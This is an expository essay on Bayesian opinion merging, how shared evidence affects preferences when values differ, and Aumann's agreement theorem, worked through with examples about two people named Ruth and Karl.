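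The same thing can still happen however small we make the doubt and however close together we bring 75 and 76, if the ranges shrink fast enough not to overlap. In a standard model, people are certain how reliable the signals are. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that every such model has a variant with vanishingly small doubt in which both people expect a substantial disagreement to last.

Not every small doubt has this effect. If Ruth and Karl had exactly the same opinion about the reliability of the studies, any difference between their final beliefs would come only from their priors and would vanish as the doubt did. If their opinions differ, then under a smoothness condition, agreement survives exactly when each would treat the share the other expects as overwhelming evidence for the same conclusion. Whether they would depends on how quickly their densities fall away from the share they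 think most likely.

Suppose that few jobs are lost and 60 per cent of studies correctly report this. Ruth expected 60 per cent of studies to be right, and Karl expected 80. The result is 20 points from what Karl expected if few jobs are lost, and 40 points from the 20 per cent he expected if many are. If his uncertainty about the share of correct studies follows a bell curve, which has thin tails, the smaller miss becomes overwhelmingly more likely than the larger one as that uncertainty shrinks, so he ends up agreeing with Ruth. If his probability density instead falls with the square of the distance, which gives it fat tails, the smaller miss remains only four times as likely. Starting from 50 per cent confidence that few jobs are lost, he stops at 80 per cent while Ruth approaches certainty. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that fat tails arise naturally when people are unsure of the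 model itself, for example when they think a bell curve is right but don't know how wide it is.

Agreement can also last a long time before it breaks down. In one of their examples, two people start at 1/3 and 2/3 with a doubt of about one in a thousand. Their expected disagreement shrinks at first, but grows rapidly after about 30 observations and eventually approaches 5/9.

It is often reasonable to become less convinced of something as more evidence of the same kind comes in. Inspectors who find nuclear residue at three sites in a country will suspect a secret weapons programme. If they find it in every building they test, they should start to suspect their instruments.

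### Evidence that nobody is sure of

So far Ruth and Karl have at least been certain of what each study reported. Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for learning without this certainty. Suppose Ruth hears a muffled radio report about a study and ends up 70 per cent confident that it found small losses. She takes a weighted average of what she would believe in each case:

new P(A) = P(A | small) × 0.7 + P(A | large) × 0.3

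With her original prior of 0.70 and the reliability she assumed for the first studies, her probability of few losses would be 0.90 if the study found small losses and 0.37 if it found large ones. Her new probability is the weighted average of these two, about 0.74. Ordinary conditioning is the special case in which one of the weights is 1.

Huttegger (2015), in *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, shows that opinions still merge if the evidence is uncertain but "solid". Stewart and Nielsen, in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, spell out the conditions. After each experience, Ruth and Karl must assign the same probabilities to what they observed. If she is 70 per cent confident in the radio report, he must be too. Karl's prior must be absolutely continuous with respect to Ruth's, as before. No series of experiences may make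 something likely that was almost impossible to begin with. Each person's successive probabilities must also form a martingale, so that neither can expect in advance to be moved in a particular direction.

Merging generally fails when the evidence is "fluid", meaning that the same experience can leave people with different probabilities for what they observed. Under a rule from the philosopher Hartry Field, for example, an experience multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. If the radio report multiplies the odds of small losses by four, someone who started at 50 per cent moves to 80, but someone who started at 20 per cent moves only to 50. Huttegger concludes that consensus nearly always emerges in some important special cases, but that we should expect lasting disagreement in many others.

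Vague reports can also lead people with the same prior to disagree. In an example from *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025), a scientific panel announces only that one of two sets of probabilities is correct. Two policymakers with the same prior each adopt the set closer to that prior. They choose different sets because they measure closeness differently, although they would agree after any ordinary piece of evidence.

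### Which failures to expect in practice

On ordinary factual questions, priors that fail to overlap are probably the least serious of these problems. Miller and Sanchirico accept that overlap is a reasonable assumption when everyone thinks the data are independent draws from the same process, with only a few unknown numbers to learn. Many everyday questions are roughly like this, such as how often a drug works or a machine breaks down. People would have to be oddly dogmatic to give zero probability to a range of answers that others took seriously. If they disagree only about whether some number is exactly one half, their practical forecasts will still converge.

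Polarisation after a small amount of evidence is probably much more common, but it doesn't have to last, because it depends on a disagreement about something else that people can often investigate too.

Doubt about what the evidence indicates is harder to remove. Freeborn and colleagues give the example of the 2018 Senate hearing at which Christine Blasey Ford accused Brett Kavanaugh, then a nominee to the US Supreme Court, of sexual assault, and he denied it. In polls before and after the hearing, the share of Americans who were unsure whom to believe fell from 42 to 22 per cent, while belief in Ford rose from 32 to 45 per cent and belief in Kavanaugh from 26 to 33. Afterwards, 73 per cent of Democrats believed her and 74 per cent of Republicans believed him. We would expect this if people had different prior opinions about which witness was reliable, though polls can't show whether viewers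 were reasoning like Bayesians or just siding with their party. In a 2025 Pew survey that Danenberg cites, 67 per cent of Americans said that partisan disagreements about basic facts come mainly from different readings of the same information.

More testimony or more studies of the same kind won't settle a dispute like this. People need an independent way to find out how often the source is right. They can compare a weather forecaster's predictions with the weather, or a cheap medical test with a more accurate one, and such checks are a large part of why ordinary factual disputes get resolved. Checks are much harder to find for a witness's memory of a private event, or for a moral intuition.

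## What merging beliefs do to preferences when values stay fixed

Suppose Ruth and Karl do find a way to check their sources, and their beliefs merge. Their preferences about the minimum wage will change too, because those preferences depend partly on their beliefs. But Bayes' rule never changes a utility function, so whether Ruth and Karl end up wanting the same policy depends on how much they wanted the same outcomes to begin with.

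### Why evidence leaves utilities alone

Economists condition a preference on some evidence E by replacing the person's probabilities with the person's probabilities given E and keeping the same utility function. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) gives this definition and an equivalent one from Savage that mentions neither probabilities nor utilities. Under Savage's definition, we find out which of two actions Ruth would prefer if she learned E by changing the actions so that the two have identical outcomes whenever E is false, and then asking which she prefers now.

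For example, Ruth could compare two plans before a study comes out. Under one plan, the government raises the minimum wage if the study finds small losses. Under the other, it leaves the wage alone even then. If the study finds large losses, both plans leave the wage alone. Write E for a finding of small losses, a for raising the wage, b for leaving it alone, and u(a, s) for the utility of what happens if the government does a in state s. The plans differ only in the states where E is true, so the difference between their expected utilities is a sum over those states:

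Σ P(s) [u(a, s) − u(b, s)] = P(E) × Σ P(s | E) [u(a, s) − u(b, s)]

The sum on the right is the advantage a wage rise will have for Ruth once she has learned E. Multiplying it by P(E) makes it smaller but can't change its sign, so she will still want to carry out the plan she preferred. This holds only if she uses the same u before and after learning E. If the study also changed her utilities, she might plan to support a rise if the losses were small, learn that they were small, and then oppose it. Dietrich notes that people who revise their preferences incoherently can't stick to their plans, and that others can exploit them with a series of bets that is sure to cost them money.

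Facts that seem to change what people want may only change what they expect to get. If Fred learns which box holds the diamond, he will prefer that box, but his desire for the diamond hasn't changed. To distinguish the two kinds of change, we have to describe outcomes fully enough to include everything the person cares about. People's basic aims do change over a lifetime, through friendship, illness or age, but Bayes' rule doesn't cover those changes. Some philosophers think that value judgements are themselves beliefs, which evidence could correct, but representing this view requires a model in which people can be uncertain about value.

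### How close shared values bring people

If Ruth and Karl have the same utility function, merging does bring their preferences together, and we can calculate how close they must be. Let M be the utility of the best possible outcome and m the utility of the worst, and let d be the total variation distance between their beliefs. For any action a whose outcome depends only on events that d covers,

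|Ruth's expected utility of a − Karl's expected utility of a| ≤ (M − m) × d

To see why, write an expected utility as the worst value plus the chances of doing better than each level t above it:

expected utility of a = m + ∫ P(utility of a > t) dt, for t from m to M

At each level, Ruth's and Karl's probabilities differ by at most d, and the levels cover a range of M − m.

After 10,000 tosses of the bent coin, the distance between Ruth's and Karl's beliefs was about 0.058. For any bet on later tosses with utilities between −10 and +10, their expected utilities can therefore differ by at most 20 × 0.058, or about 1.2. When they compare two bets, the gap can be twice as large, because Ruth might value one bet more than Karl does and the other less. So if Ruth thinks one bet is better than another by more than about 2.3, Karl must prefer it too. They can still disagree about near-ties, but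 then each expects to lose little utility by following the other's advice. The 2.3 threshold shrinks to zero as the distance does. It applies to all such bets at once, including bets that someone invents after seeing the tosses.

The guarantee depends on the utilities being bounded. If a catastrophe has a utility of −1,000,000, a difference of 0.001 in its probability changes an expected utility by 1,000. People who fear a disaster equally may therefore need a lot of evidence before they agree about a small risk of it. If there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be, the bound gives no guarantee.

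Ruth and Karl's beliefs about the events that matter to the policy also have to merge. When they disagreed about how to interpret the minimum wage studies, they always made the same forecasts of future studies, but their probabilities of few job losses settled at 0.8 and 0.2. Given their shared starting utilities of +10 and −10, the expected utility of a wage rise would stay at +6 for Ruth and −6 for Karl, so they would keep voting against each other despite having the same values and evidence.

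### Three disputes about a bridge

*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015) gives an example in which people's values differ. A poor country with old crafts and traditional farming could build a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour, and everyone in the country wants it built. Some want to be rid of the old way of life and expect the neighbour's goods and techniques to sweep it away. The rest love the old way of life and think their country is too small to interest the neighbour's businesses, so they expect the bridge just to make life a little more convenient.

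Suppose Ruth and Karl live there. For simplicity, let the bridge be worth either +1 or −1 to each of them, depending on whether it brings a large increase in trade, and let having no bridge be worth 0. Evidence from other borders later convinces them both that a large increase is about 99 per cent likely.

| Dispute | Utility of the bridge with a flood / without one | Probability of a flood at first | Expected utility at first | Expected utility once both reach 0.99 |
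|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same values, opposite beliefs | Ruth +1 / −1, Karl +1 / −1 | Ruth 0.9, Karl 0.1 | Ruth +0.8, Karl −0.8 | Ruth +0.98, Karl +0.98 |
| Opposite values, same beliefs | Ruth +1 / −1, Karl −1 / +1 | Ruth 0.9, Karl 0.9 | Ruth +0.8, Karl −0.8 | Ruth +0.98, Karl −0.98 |
| Opposite values, opposite beliefs | Ruth +1 / −1, Karl −1 / +1 | Ruth 0.9, Karl 0.1 | Ruth +0.8, Karl +0.8 | Ruth +0.98, Karl −0.98 |

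The evidence ends Ruth and Karl's dispute if they share their values, but leaves them slightly further apart than before if they share only their beliefs. In both cases the bridge is initially worth +0.8 to Ruth and −0.8 to Karl, so nobody could tell from their votes or how strongly they felt which dispute evidence would settle.

When both their values and their beliefs are opposed, Ruth and Karl agree completely about the bridge at first, and the evidence then makes them disagree. Karl turns against the bridge once he thinks a flood is more likely than not, which takes evidence that favours a flood by more than 9 to 1. If the evidence had gone against a flood instead, Ruth would have turned against the bridge. Whatever probability p of a flood they come to share, the bridge is worth 2p − 1 to Ruth and 1 − 2p to Karl, so they can't both gain from it.

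### Agreements that evidence breaks up

Mongin calls this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*: people prefer the same thing for conflicting reasons. He shows how to construct it in general. Take an event E that Ruth thinks more likely than not and Karl thinks less likely than not, and two outcomes, c and c′, such that Ruth prefers c and Karl prefers c′. Action a leads to c if E happens and to c′ if it doesn't, while action b does the reverse. For each person, the advantage of a over b is

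(2P(E) − 1) × (u(c) − u(c′))

Both factors are positive for Ruth and negative for Karl, so they both prefer a. If evidence then brings their probabilities for E onto the same side of one half, the first factor will have the same sign for both of them but the second will still have opposite signs, so one of them will no longer prefer a.

Mongin finds that, under Savage's axioms, there are infinitely many such pairs of actions for any two people who have different probabilities and rank some two outcomes in opposite orders. This result covers all conceivable actions, so it can't show how many of the agreements in real politics are like this.

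He was arguing against the Pareto principle, the basic rule of welfare economics that society should prefer one option to another if everyone in it does. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, make the same objection using the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to calling it off and −5 to being killed, so he will want to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six. Each is at least 85 per cent sure that he will win. If they had similar beliefs there would be no duel, because they can't both have a five in six chance of winning. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, though they don't conclude that society should forbid it. They would apply the Pareto principle only to choices where everyone agrees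 on how likely the outcomes are.

Dietrich thinks even this is too generous, because people can agree on a probability for conflicting reasons. Suppose everyone in Britain is confident that leaving the European Union will harm the economy. Some think the government's advisers have predicted harm and are right, while others think the advisers have denied it and are wrong. If the advisers' report comes out, it will undermine one group's reasons whatever it contains, and people who shared a belief and a concern for the economy may end up on opposite sides. More evidence about the economy could eventually bring them back together, since they want the same thing.

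People with different values can still prefer the same option after their beliefs merge. In Dietrich's version of the duel, one man is so obsessed with honour that he gives his own death a utility of 0 instead of −5. If both men come to think that his opponent has a 90 per cent chance of winning, the duel is worth +0.4 to the opponent and +0.1 to him, so they will still fight.

### Multiplying probabilities by utilities

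One might try to derive the convergence of values from the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. The theorem doesn't include utilities, so we have to add them.

Suppose Ruth cares about how an endless sequence of coin tosses turns out. Her utility u for the sequence is always positive and never goes above some maximum. Multiply her probability for each set of sequences by the average utility of the sequences in it, then rescale so that the total is 1:

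P\*(A) = E[u × 1{A}] / E[u]

P\*(A) is the share of Ruth's expected utility that comes from sequences in A. Mathematically, P\* is another set of probabilities. Since u is never zero, P\* gives zero to the same events as her real probabilities P. We can define Q\* in the same way from Karl's probabilities Q and his utility v. If P and Q give zero to the same events, then so do P\* and Q\*, and by the theorem they must merge. Nothing in this depends on what Ruth and Karl want, so shared evidence seems to unite people whatever their values.

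Preferences can stay opposed even when P\* and Q\* merge. Suppose Ruth and Karl both know a coin is fair. Ruth's utility u starts at 2, and the first toss adds 1/2 if it lands heads or subtracts 1/2 if it lands tails. The second toss adds or subtracts 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on. Karl's utility v is the same with heads and tails swapped, so v = 4 − u. Before the first toss, P\*, which weights the coin's probabilities by Ruth's utility, gives heads 0.625, and Q\*, which weights them by Karl's, gives it 0.375. By the eleventh toss, both are within 0.0003 of 0.5. Yet Ruth still wants that toss to land heads and Karl still wants tails, as they do for every later toss.

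P\* and Q\* merge only because the eleventh toss is worth so little, 1/2048, compared with a total utility of at least 1. The formula for the distance between two forecasts, with u in place of the likelihood ratio, gives the distance between P\* and P after n tosses:

Eₙ[|u − Uₙ|] / (2Uₙ), where Uₙ = Eₙ[u]

This is half the movement Ruth still expects in her utility, as a fraction of the total utility she expects. A bounded utility has to settle as the tosses come in, for the same reason the likelihood ratio did. So the merging of P\* and Q\* means only that little utility remains at stake relative to the total, and that both have turned back into ordinary beliefs about the coin.

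We can make the gap almost disappear without any evidence. Adding 1,000 to all of Ruth's utilities doesn't change her preferences, because the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary, but it lowers the probability of heads on the first toss under P\* from 0.625 to about 0.5002. Since we can shrink the gap without changing any of her preferences, it doesn't measure what she wants.

### Caution about unknown odds

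Merging can apply to people's caution about uncertain odds as well as to their probabilities. Many people don't feel they know the odds well enough to settle on one set, and prefer actions that would turn out tolerably whichever odds are right. Pivato and Tchouante (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, point out that reasonable people can differ in this caution, just as they can in their probabilities. Bier and Engelage (2010), in *Merging of Opinions under Uncertainty*, give conditions under which such differences stop affecting how people value a given project.

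In their model, a cautious person considers many probability distributions R and values an uncertain payoff X at

the smallest value of E_R[X | data] + α(R), over all R

The penalty α(R) is large for distributions that the person doesn't take seriously. In a standard special case, the person has a best guess at the odds, and the penalty grows as R gets further from it. The value of X is then −δ ln E[e^(−X/δ)], where the expectation E uses the best-guess odds. A small δ represents a very cautious person.

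Suppose Ruth has a δ of 200 and Karl a δ of 50, and their best guess is that a bet is equally likely to pay $100 or nothing. Ruth values it at about $44 and Karl at about $28. Later evidence makes them both 99 per cent sure that the bet will pay, and they now value it at about $99 and $97. Karl is still as cautious as before, so they would value a new bet with the original odds at $44 and $28 again. The same formula describes some people who know the odds and dislike risk, so differences in risk aversion can also stop mattering once an outcome is nearly certain.

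Bier and Engelage prove that people's valuations of any one bounded payoff converge if they agree on which events are possible and their penalties meet some technical conditions, including that the penalty on at least one distribution shrinks to zero as evidence accumulates. The valuations approach the expected payoff under the true distribution and, because the data eventually reveal the outcome, the payoff itself. The theorem applies to a payoff chosen in advance, not to an endless series of new bets.

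Bier and Engelage assume that everyone is indifferent to ordinary risk and is evaluating the same payoff, so people's preferences differ only in their caution about unknown odds. Mina's dread of unemployment belongs to her utility function, so the result doesn't apply to it. If Karl had to pay whatever Ruth received, their valuations would approach X and −X.

### What happens when researchers supply the facts

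Waiting for people's beliefs to merge is impractical, but researchers can give people facts and see whether their policy preferences change in response. In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015) surveyed about 4,000 Americans online in 2011 and 2012. They showed a random half of them interactive information about inequality, including where their household stood in the income distribution and what it would have earned if growth since 1980 had been evenly shared. They also told this group that economic growth had been faster in periods with high top tax rates, and that only the largest 0.1 per cent of estates pay the estate tax.

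| Response | Without the information | Effect of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality has increased | 73.8% | +12 points |
| Inequality is a very serious problem | 28.5% | +10 points |
| Preferred average tax rate for the richest 1 per cent | 30.2% | +0.9 points |
| Supports a higher minimum wage | 69.0% | +3 points |
| Supports a higher estate tax | 17.1% | +36 points |

Apart from the estate tax, people's views of inequality changed much more than their views of what to do about it. The experiment can't establish that their values kept their policy preferences from changing, because those preferences also depend on other beliefs. The information about inequality had no bearing on how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate, for example. People also had little faith in the government. Some 89 per cent agreed that politicians work to enrich themselves and their biggest donors,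 and when Kuziemko and colleagues lowered people's trust in a follow-up experiment, support fell for every anti-poverty policy they asked about except the minimum wage. This distrust is largely a belief about what governments will do with the money, so better evidence might change it.

We would expect the estate tax result if many people had opposed the tax because they were badly wrong about who paid it. They could have changed sides as Mina did, without changing their values. The effect was almost as large a month later. One weakness of the experiment is that 20 per cent of those assigned to receive the information dropped out, compared with 9 per cent of the others, although those who finished were similar in most measured respects.

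Accurate information typically has small effects on policy preferences. Marino, Iacono and Mollerstrom (2024), in *(Mis-)Perceptions, information, and political polarization*, reviewed 59 studies of how it affects support for redistribution. Blesse, Lergetporer and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Support Information Campaigns about Inequality?*, give the counts from that review. Of 185 estimated effects on support, 63 per cent were not statistically significant, 23 per cent were increases and 14 per cent were decreases. Of 403 estimates of whether information changed the gap between groups such as left and right, 78 per cent showed no significant effect, 12 per cent showed a wider gap and 10 per cent a narrower one. Yet when Marino and colleagues described one of three such studies to each of 900 Americans, 52 per cent guessed that the information had reduced polarisation.

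Blesse and colleagues then ran an experiment with 3,066 people in Germany, showing some of them the 63 per cent figure. Among those who saw it, the share who thought that information campaigns usually have no effect on support for redistribution rose from 46 to 63 per cent. Support for campaigns didn't change noticeably, even though people who doubted that campaigns work were generally less keen on them. Nor was there a noticeable change in donations to a research group on inequality or sign-ups to its newsletter. About 40 per cent of respondents said an informed public is important because democracy needs one. For people who support campaigns for that reason, it may not matter whether anyone changes their mind about redistribution, just as the number of jobs lost didn't decide the matter for Ivan.

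Even so, a belief could explain this result too, such as the belief that informed citizens choose better governments. People's preferences about a policy depend on everything they expect it to do, and these experiments change only one or two of those expectations. To isolate values, researchers could describe the outcomes in full, with a specific rise in pay and number of jobs lost, and ask people to rank them before and after they learn the facts.

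## Why people with a common prior cannot agree to disagree

So far, Ruth and Karl have started with different opinions and looked at the same evidence. Aumann's theorem covers the opposite case, in which people start with the same opinions and learn different things. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Neither person has to know what the other has learned. The theorem applies at a single moment, so it doesn't require endless data.

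### What each person knows about the other

Suppose someone draws one of nine balls, numbered 1 to 9 and all equally likely. Ruth learns only which range the number is in: 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Karl also learns only a range, but his are 1–4, 5–8 and 9 alone. Each knows which ranges the other uses, and both want to know whether the ball is one of the two numbered 3 and 4.

A person's *information partition* divides the possible states into cells, where each cell is a group of states that the person can't tell apart:

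- Ruth: {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {7, 8, 9}
- Karl: {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8}, {9}

Their common prior gives each ball a probability of 1/9, and each person conditions it on the cell that contains the ball. If the ball is number 1, Ruth thinks there is a 1/3 chance that the number is 3 or 4, and Karl thinks there is a 1/2 chance.

Ruth and Karl can work out each other's probabilities before either of them speaks. Ruth can tell that Karl has narrowed the ball down to {1, 2, 3, 4}, so his probability must be 1/2. Karl can tell that Ruth has narrowed it down to either {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}, and her probability is 1/3 either way. So two people can know each other's opinions and still disagree. But Karl can't rule out ball 4. If it were ball 4, Ruth would have narrowed it down to {4, 5, 6} and couldn't tell whether his probability was 1/2 or 0. Karl therefore doesn't know that Ruth knows his opinion,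 so his opinion isn't common knowledge.

Liang works out what is common knowledge by imagining an ant that starts at the true state. It can walk anywhere within a cell, and it can jump from a state in one person's partition to the same state in the other's. From ball 1 it can walk to 2 and 3 in Ruth's partition, then to 4 in Karl's, then to 5 and 6 in Ruth's, and eventually to all nine. An event is common knowledge if it includes every state the ant can reach, so Ruth and Karl have common knowledge only that the ball is one of the nine.

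### The proof

C is the set of states that the ant can reach. The ant can explore all of any cell it enters, so C can be divided into complete cells of Ruth's, and also into complete cells of Karl's.

Now suppose it is common knowledge that Ruth's probability for an event A is r and Karl's is k. Then Ruth's probability must be r in every one of her cells inside C. If those cells are C₁, C₂ and so on, then for each of them

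P(A and Cᵢ) = r × P(Cᵢ)

Adding these equations together gives

P(A and C) = r × P(C)

so r = P(A | C). The same steps with Karl's cells give k = P(A | C), so r = k. In other words, Ruth's probability for A given C is an average of her probabilities in the separate cells, and if they are all r, the average is r too. The common prior matters because the same P appears in both calculations.

Aumann called the result mathematically trivial once the framework is in place. The averaging argument extends from probabilities to decisions, but only for people who would make the same decision if they had the same information.

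### Reaching agreement by talking

Common knowledge of each other's opinions is a demanding condition, but conversation can produce it. Suppose the ball is number 1, and Ruth and Karl take turns announcing their probabilities that the number is 3 or 4.

1. Ruth says 1/3. This rules out 7, 8 and 9, but Karl had already ruled them out.
2. Karl says 1/2. This tells Ruth that the number is 1–4, which she also knew.
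3. Ruth says 1/3 again. If the ball had been number 4, she would have started in {4, 5, 6}, and Karl's 1/2 would have told her that it was 4. She would then have said 1. So Karl can rule out 4.
4. Karl says 1/3.

Ruth changed Karl's mind just by repeating herself.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that any such exchange ends in agreement if there are finitely many states. Whenever the listener learns something new from an announcement, at least one of the listener's cells splits, and this can happen only finitely many times. Once neither person can learn anything from the other's announcements, their opinions are common knowledge, so by Aumann's theorem the opinions are equal. According to Liang, this takes fewer steps than the total number of cells in the two partitions. Ruth's and Karl's partitions have six cells in total.

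Two people may agree without having used everything they know. Suppose Ruth sees one fair coin land heads and Karl sees another land heads, and they want to know whether the coins match. Each thinks there is a 50 per cent chance, and neither learns anything from hearing the other's estimate. They agree immediately, although they would have been certain of a match if they had described what they saw. Liang gives an example with the same structure.

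Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) showed that two rational people can repeat different opinions for any number of rounds and then suddenly agree. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) shows that almost any finite series of opinions could be the start of a rational conversation. For example, two people could both say 1/4 twice and then both jump to 3/4. The only exception is when one person claims to be certain and the other doesn't immediately agree. So a record of disagreement can't by itself prove that people are irrational or that their priors differ.

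### How long agreement takes

If Ruth and Karl know a great deal, we might expect them to need a very long conversation. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, initially expected this too, but proved that they don't. Suppose they want their probabilities to be within ε of each other, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. They need at most

1 / (δε²)

announcements, however much they know. To get within 25 percentage points with a probability of 75 per cent, for example, they need at most 64.

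The proof follows the average square of their estimates. Let R be the probability that Ruth announces, and K Karl's probability after he hears it. Karl now knows everything that her announcement conveys, and possibly more. So if we average K over all the states in which Ruth would have announced the same R, we get R. It follows that

E[K²] = E[R²] + E[(K − R)²]

where E is the average over the common prior. As long as they differ by more than ε with a probability of at least δ, the last term is greater than δε². Each announcement therefore raises the average square by more than δε², and since the average square can't exceed 1, there can be at most 1/(δε²) such announcements. With the nine balls, it rises from 2/27 to 3/27 to 4/27 and then stops, because they agree.

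Ruth and Karl can avoid sending exact probabilities, which can take many digits to write down, by saying only whether their estimate is higher than, lower than or close to that of an imaginary listener who has heard only the conversation. Each message then takes two bits, and the number of messages is still on the order of 1/(δε²). So for a fixed δ, the conversation takes on the order of 1/ε² bits. Agreeing exactly can take many more. If each person knows n bits of information, they may have to exchange all 2n.

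Computation is a bigger obstacle than communication. Aaronson gives a method that people with limited computing power could use to imitate perfect Bayesians. Its running time doesn't depend on n but grows exponentially with 1/ε⁶, so the method isn't practical.

The guaranteed high probability of agreement also comes from the common prior. Ruth and Karl both expect to agree soon, just as Karl was certain that their opinions about the coin would merge. If their shared prior is badly wrong, they may be in a state of the world that both considered almost impossible, and the conversation could last much longer.

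Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice replies that she thinks it is 90 per cent. If they are Bayesians with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90 per cent on average, with some chance that it will be higher than hers. In real arguments, as Aaronson (2015) points out in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, we normally expect people to move a little towards us and stay on their own side. So at least one of the theorem's conditions must usually fail.

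### Conditions that the theorem leaves unstated

Some of those conditions are easy to miss. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies four things that Aumann's proof requires to be common knowledge:

- which prior the two people share
- that both of them update by conditioning
- that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it
- that both of them update only on truths.

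It isn't enough for these things to be true. Suppose there are six possible situations. Karl's prior makes them equally likely, and he learns whether the situation is 1–2, 3–4 or 5–6. He always thinks there is a 1/2 chance that its number is even. Ruth learns whether it is 1–3 or 4–6. In situations 1–3 she has the same prior as Karl, so she thinks there is a 1/3 chance of an even number. In situations 4–6 she would have had a different prior, which makes situation 5 four times as likely as any other. Her probability of an even number would then be

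(1 + 1) / (1 + 4 + 1) = 1/3

So it is common knowledge that Karl thinks 1/2 and Ruth thinks 1/3. If situation 1 is the actual one, they have the same prior and both condition on true information, yet they openly disagree. Ruth can't rule out situation 3, and in situation 3 Karl couldn't rule out situation 4, where Ruth's prior would have been different.

Lederman shows that two people can disagree even if it is common knowledge that they share a prior, as long as it isn't common knowledge which prior they share. In Lederman's example, one person's probability stays at 2/3 and the other's at 1/2. People could be in this position if they are confident of each other's rationality but unsure what rationality requires, such as how likely they should consider a physics theory before seeing any evidence.

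The possibility of a mistake in updating can have the same effect. Suppose Ruth and Karl agree that the six situations are equally likely. Karl learns whether the situation is 1–3 or 4–6, so he always thinks there is a 1/3 chance that it is 1 or 6. Ruth learns whether it is 1–2 or 3–6. In situations 1 and 2 she correctly says 1/2. In the others she should say 1/4, but she would mistakenly say 1/2 there too. So even in situation 1, where Ruth makes no mistake, Karl can't tell from her announcement whether she has learned 1–2 or 3–6.

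In Lederman's example of failing to know what one knows, Clarisse sees a rectangle from a distance and can't distinguish lengths that differ by less than 0.6 cm. If it measures 10 × 10 cm, she knows that it isn't 11 × 10.5. But it might be 10.5 × 10.5 for all she knows, and in that case she couldn't rule out 11 × 10.5. So she doesn't know that she knows. Lederman chooses eight equally likely outcomes so that Clarisse always gives a probability of 1/2 to the rectangle being one of the more extreme sizes. Walter, who can't see the rectangle, always gives it 5/8.

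A coin example shows the need for true evidence. Suppose Karl sees a fair coin land heads and is certain of it, but he would have been just as certain of heads if it had landed tails. If Ruth knows this and hasn't seen the coin, she learns nothing from his certainty and stays at 50 per cent, even though he is right.

Lederman acknowledges that these small examples feel artificial. The numbers have to be chosen so that people's announcements reveal nothing about which cell they are in. In the example with two possible priors, Ruth and Karl would agree if they told each other what they had learned. But Karl can't resolve their disagreement by telling Ruth that he saw heads when she doesn't trust his eyesight. Doubts like hers are probably much more common than the carefully balanced cases.

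A common prior also doesn't settle what people should believe after learning something they considered impossible. Suppose Ruth and Karl are both certain that suspect D committed a crime. Ruth then learns that it was B or C, and Karl learns that it was A, B or C. Their prior gave all three a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine how they should divide their suspicion. Ruth could become certain that it was B and Karl that it was C, and their disagreement could be common knowledge.

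Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, use an example like this to find out what agreement depends on. They replace the common prior with a weaker condition, roughly that two people would have the same probabilities if they had the same information. They also assume that people are certain of their own probabilities and treat anything they are certain of as part of their information. Together, these conditions rule out open disagreement, even if people's information doesn't divide into separate cells.

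### What it means to have a common prior

Many priors fit Ruth's current beliefs, because those beliefs fix how she divides her probability within each cell but not how likely the cells are. *Common Priors and Markov Chains* (Samet 1996) defines a common prior as a distribution that fits everyone's beliefs in this way. The definition depends only on the beliefs people have, or would have in other states, and not on their past.

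With finitely many states, we can test whether two people have a common prior by looking for a bet that both would expect to profit from in every state. They have a common prior if and only if no such bet exists. Hellman (2007), in *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, credits Morris, Samet and Feinberg with independently proving this.

In the example where Ruth might have had a different prior, such a bet exists. Suppose Ruth pays Karl $7 if the situation's number is even, and he pays her $5 if it is odd. Their expected gains are

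Karl: 1/2 × 7 − 1/2 × 5 = +$1

Ruth: 2/3 × 5 − 1/3 × 7 = +$1

and these are the same in all six situations. If one prior fitted both people's beliefs, averaging over the situations would give each of them an expected gain of $1 under that prior. This is impossible, because whatever one wins the other loses. So although Ruth and Karl share a prior in situation 1, they don't have a common prior in Samet's sense, which covers all six. Lederman's answer is that the usual argument for common priors only supports the claim that rational people actually share one, not that they would do so in every situation they can imagine.

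The proof in the other direction is geometric. *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets* (Samet, 1998) treats each person's possible priors as a set of points with no dents or holes. If Ruth's and Karl's sets don't overlap, a flat surface can separate them, and its slope gives the payoffs of a bet that both would accept.

In the nine-ball example, Ruth and Karl do have a common prior, but they may still be tempted to bet. Suppose Ruth pays Karl $7 if the number is 3 or 4, and he pays her $5 otherwise. When the ball is number 1, both initially expect to gain $1. But Karl would refuse if his information were {5, 6, 7, 8} or {9}, so when he accepts, Ruth learns that the number is 1–4. If it were 4, she would now know that and back out. When she doesn't, Karl rules out 4, expects to lose $1, and backs out. *Agreeing to agree* (Lehrer and Samet, 2011) describes how this happens in general.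 People's willingness to bet keeps revealing information until one of them refuses.

### Whether people have one

The economist John Harsanyi argued that people's probabilities should differ only because their information does. People often take this to mean that there was once a time when everyone had the same information and beliefs. Hellman notes the obvious objection that there was never such a time. People receive different sensory data from birth and interpret them differently.

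The betting test doesn't need this history, because it applies to people's present beliefs. But without the history, we need another reason to expect people to pass the test, such as an argument that rationality or their shared origins require it. Aumann acknowledged that the theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi's view, since people who respect each other's opinions often disagree. He didn't think this evidence was conclusive, because such people may still suspect each other of systematic biases.

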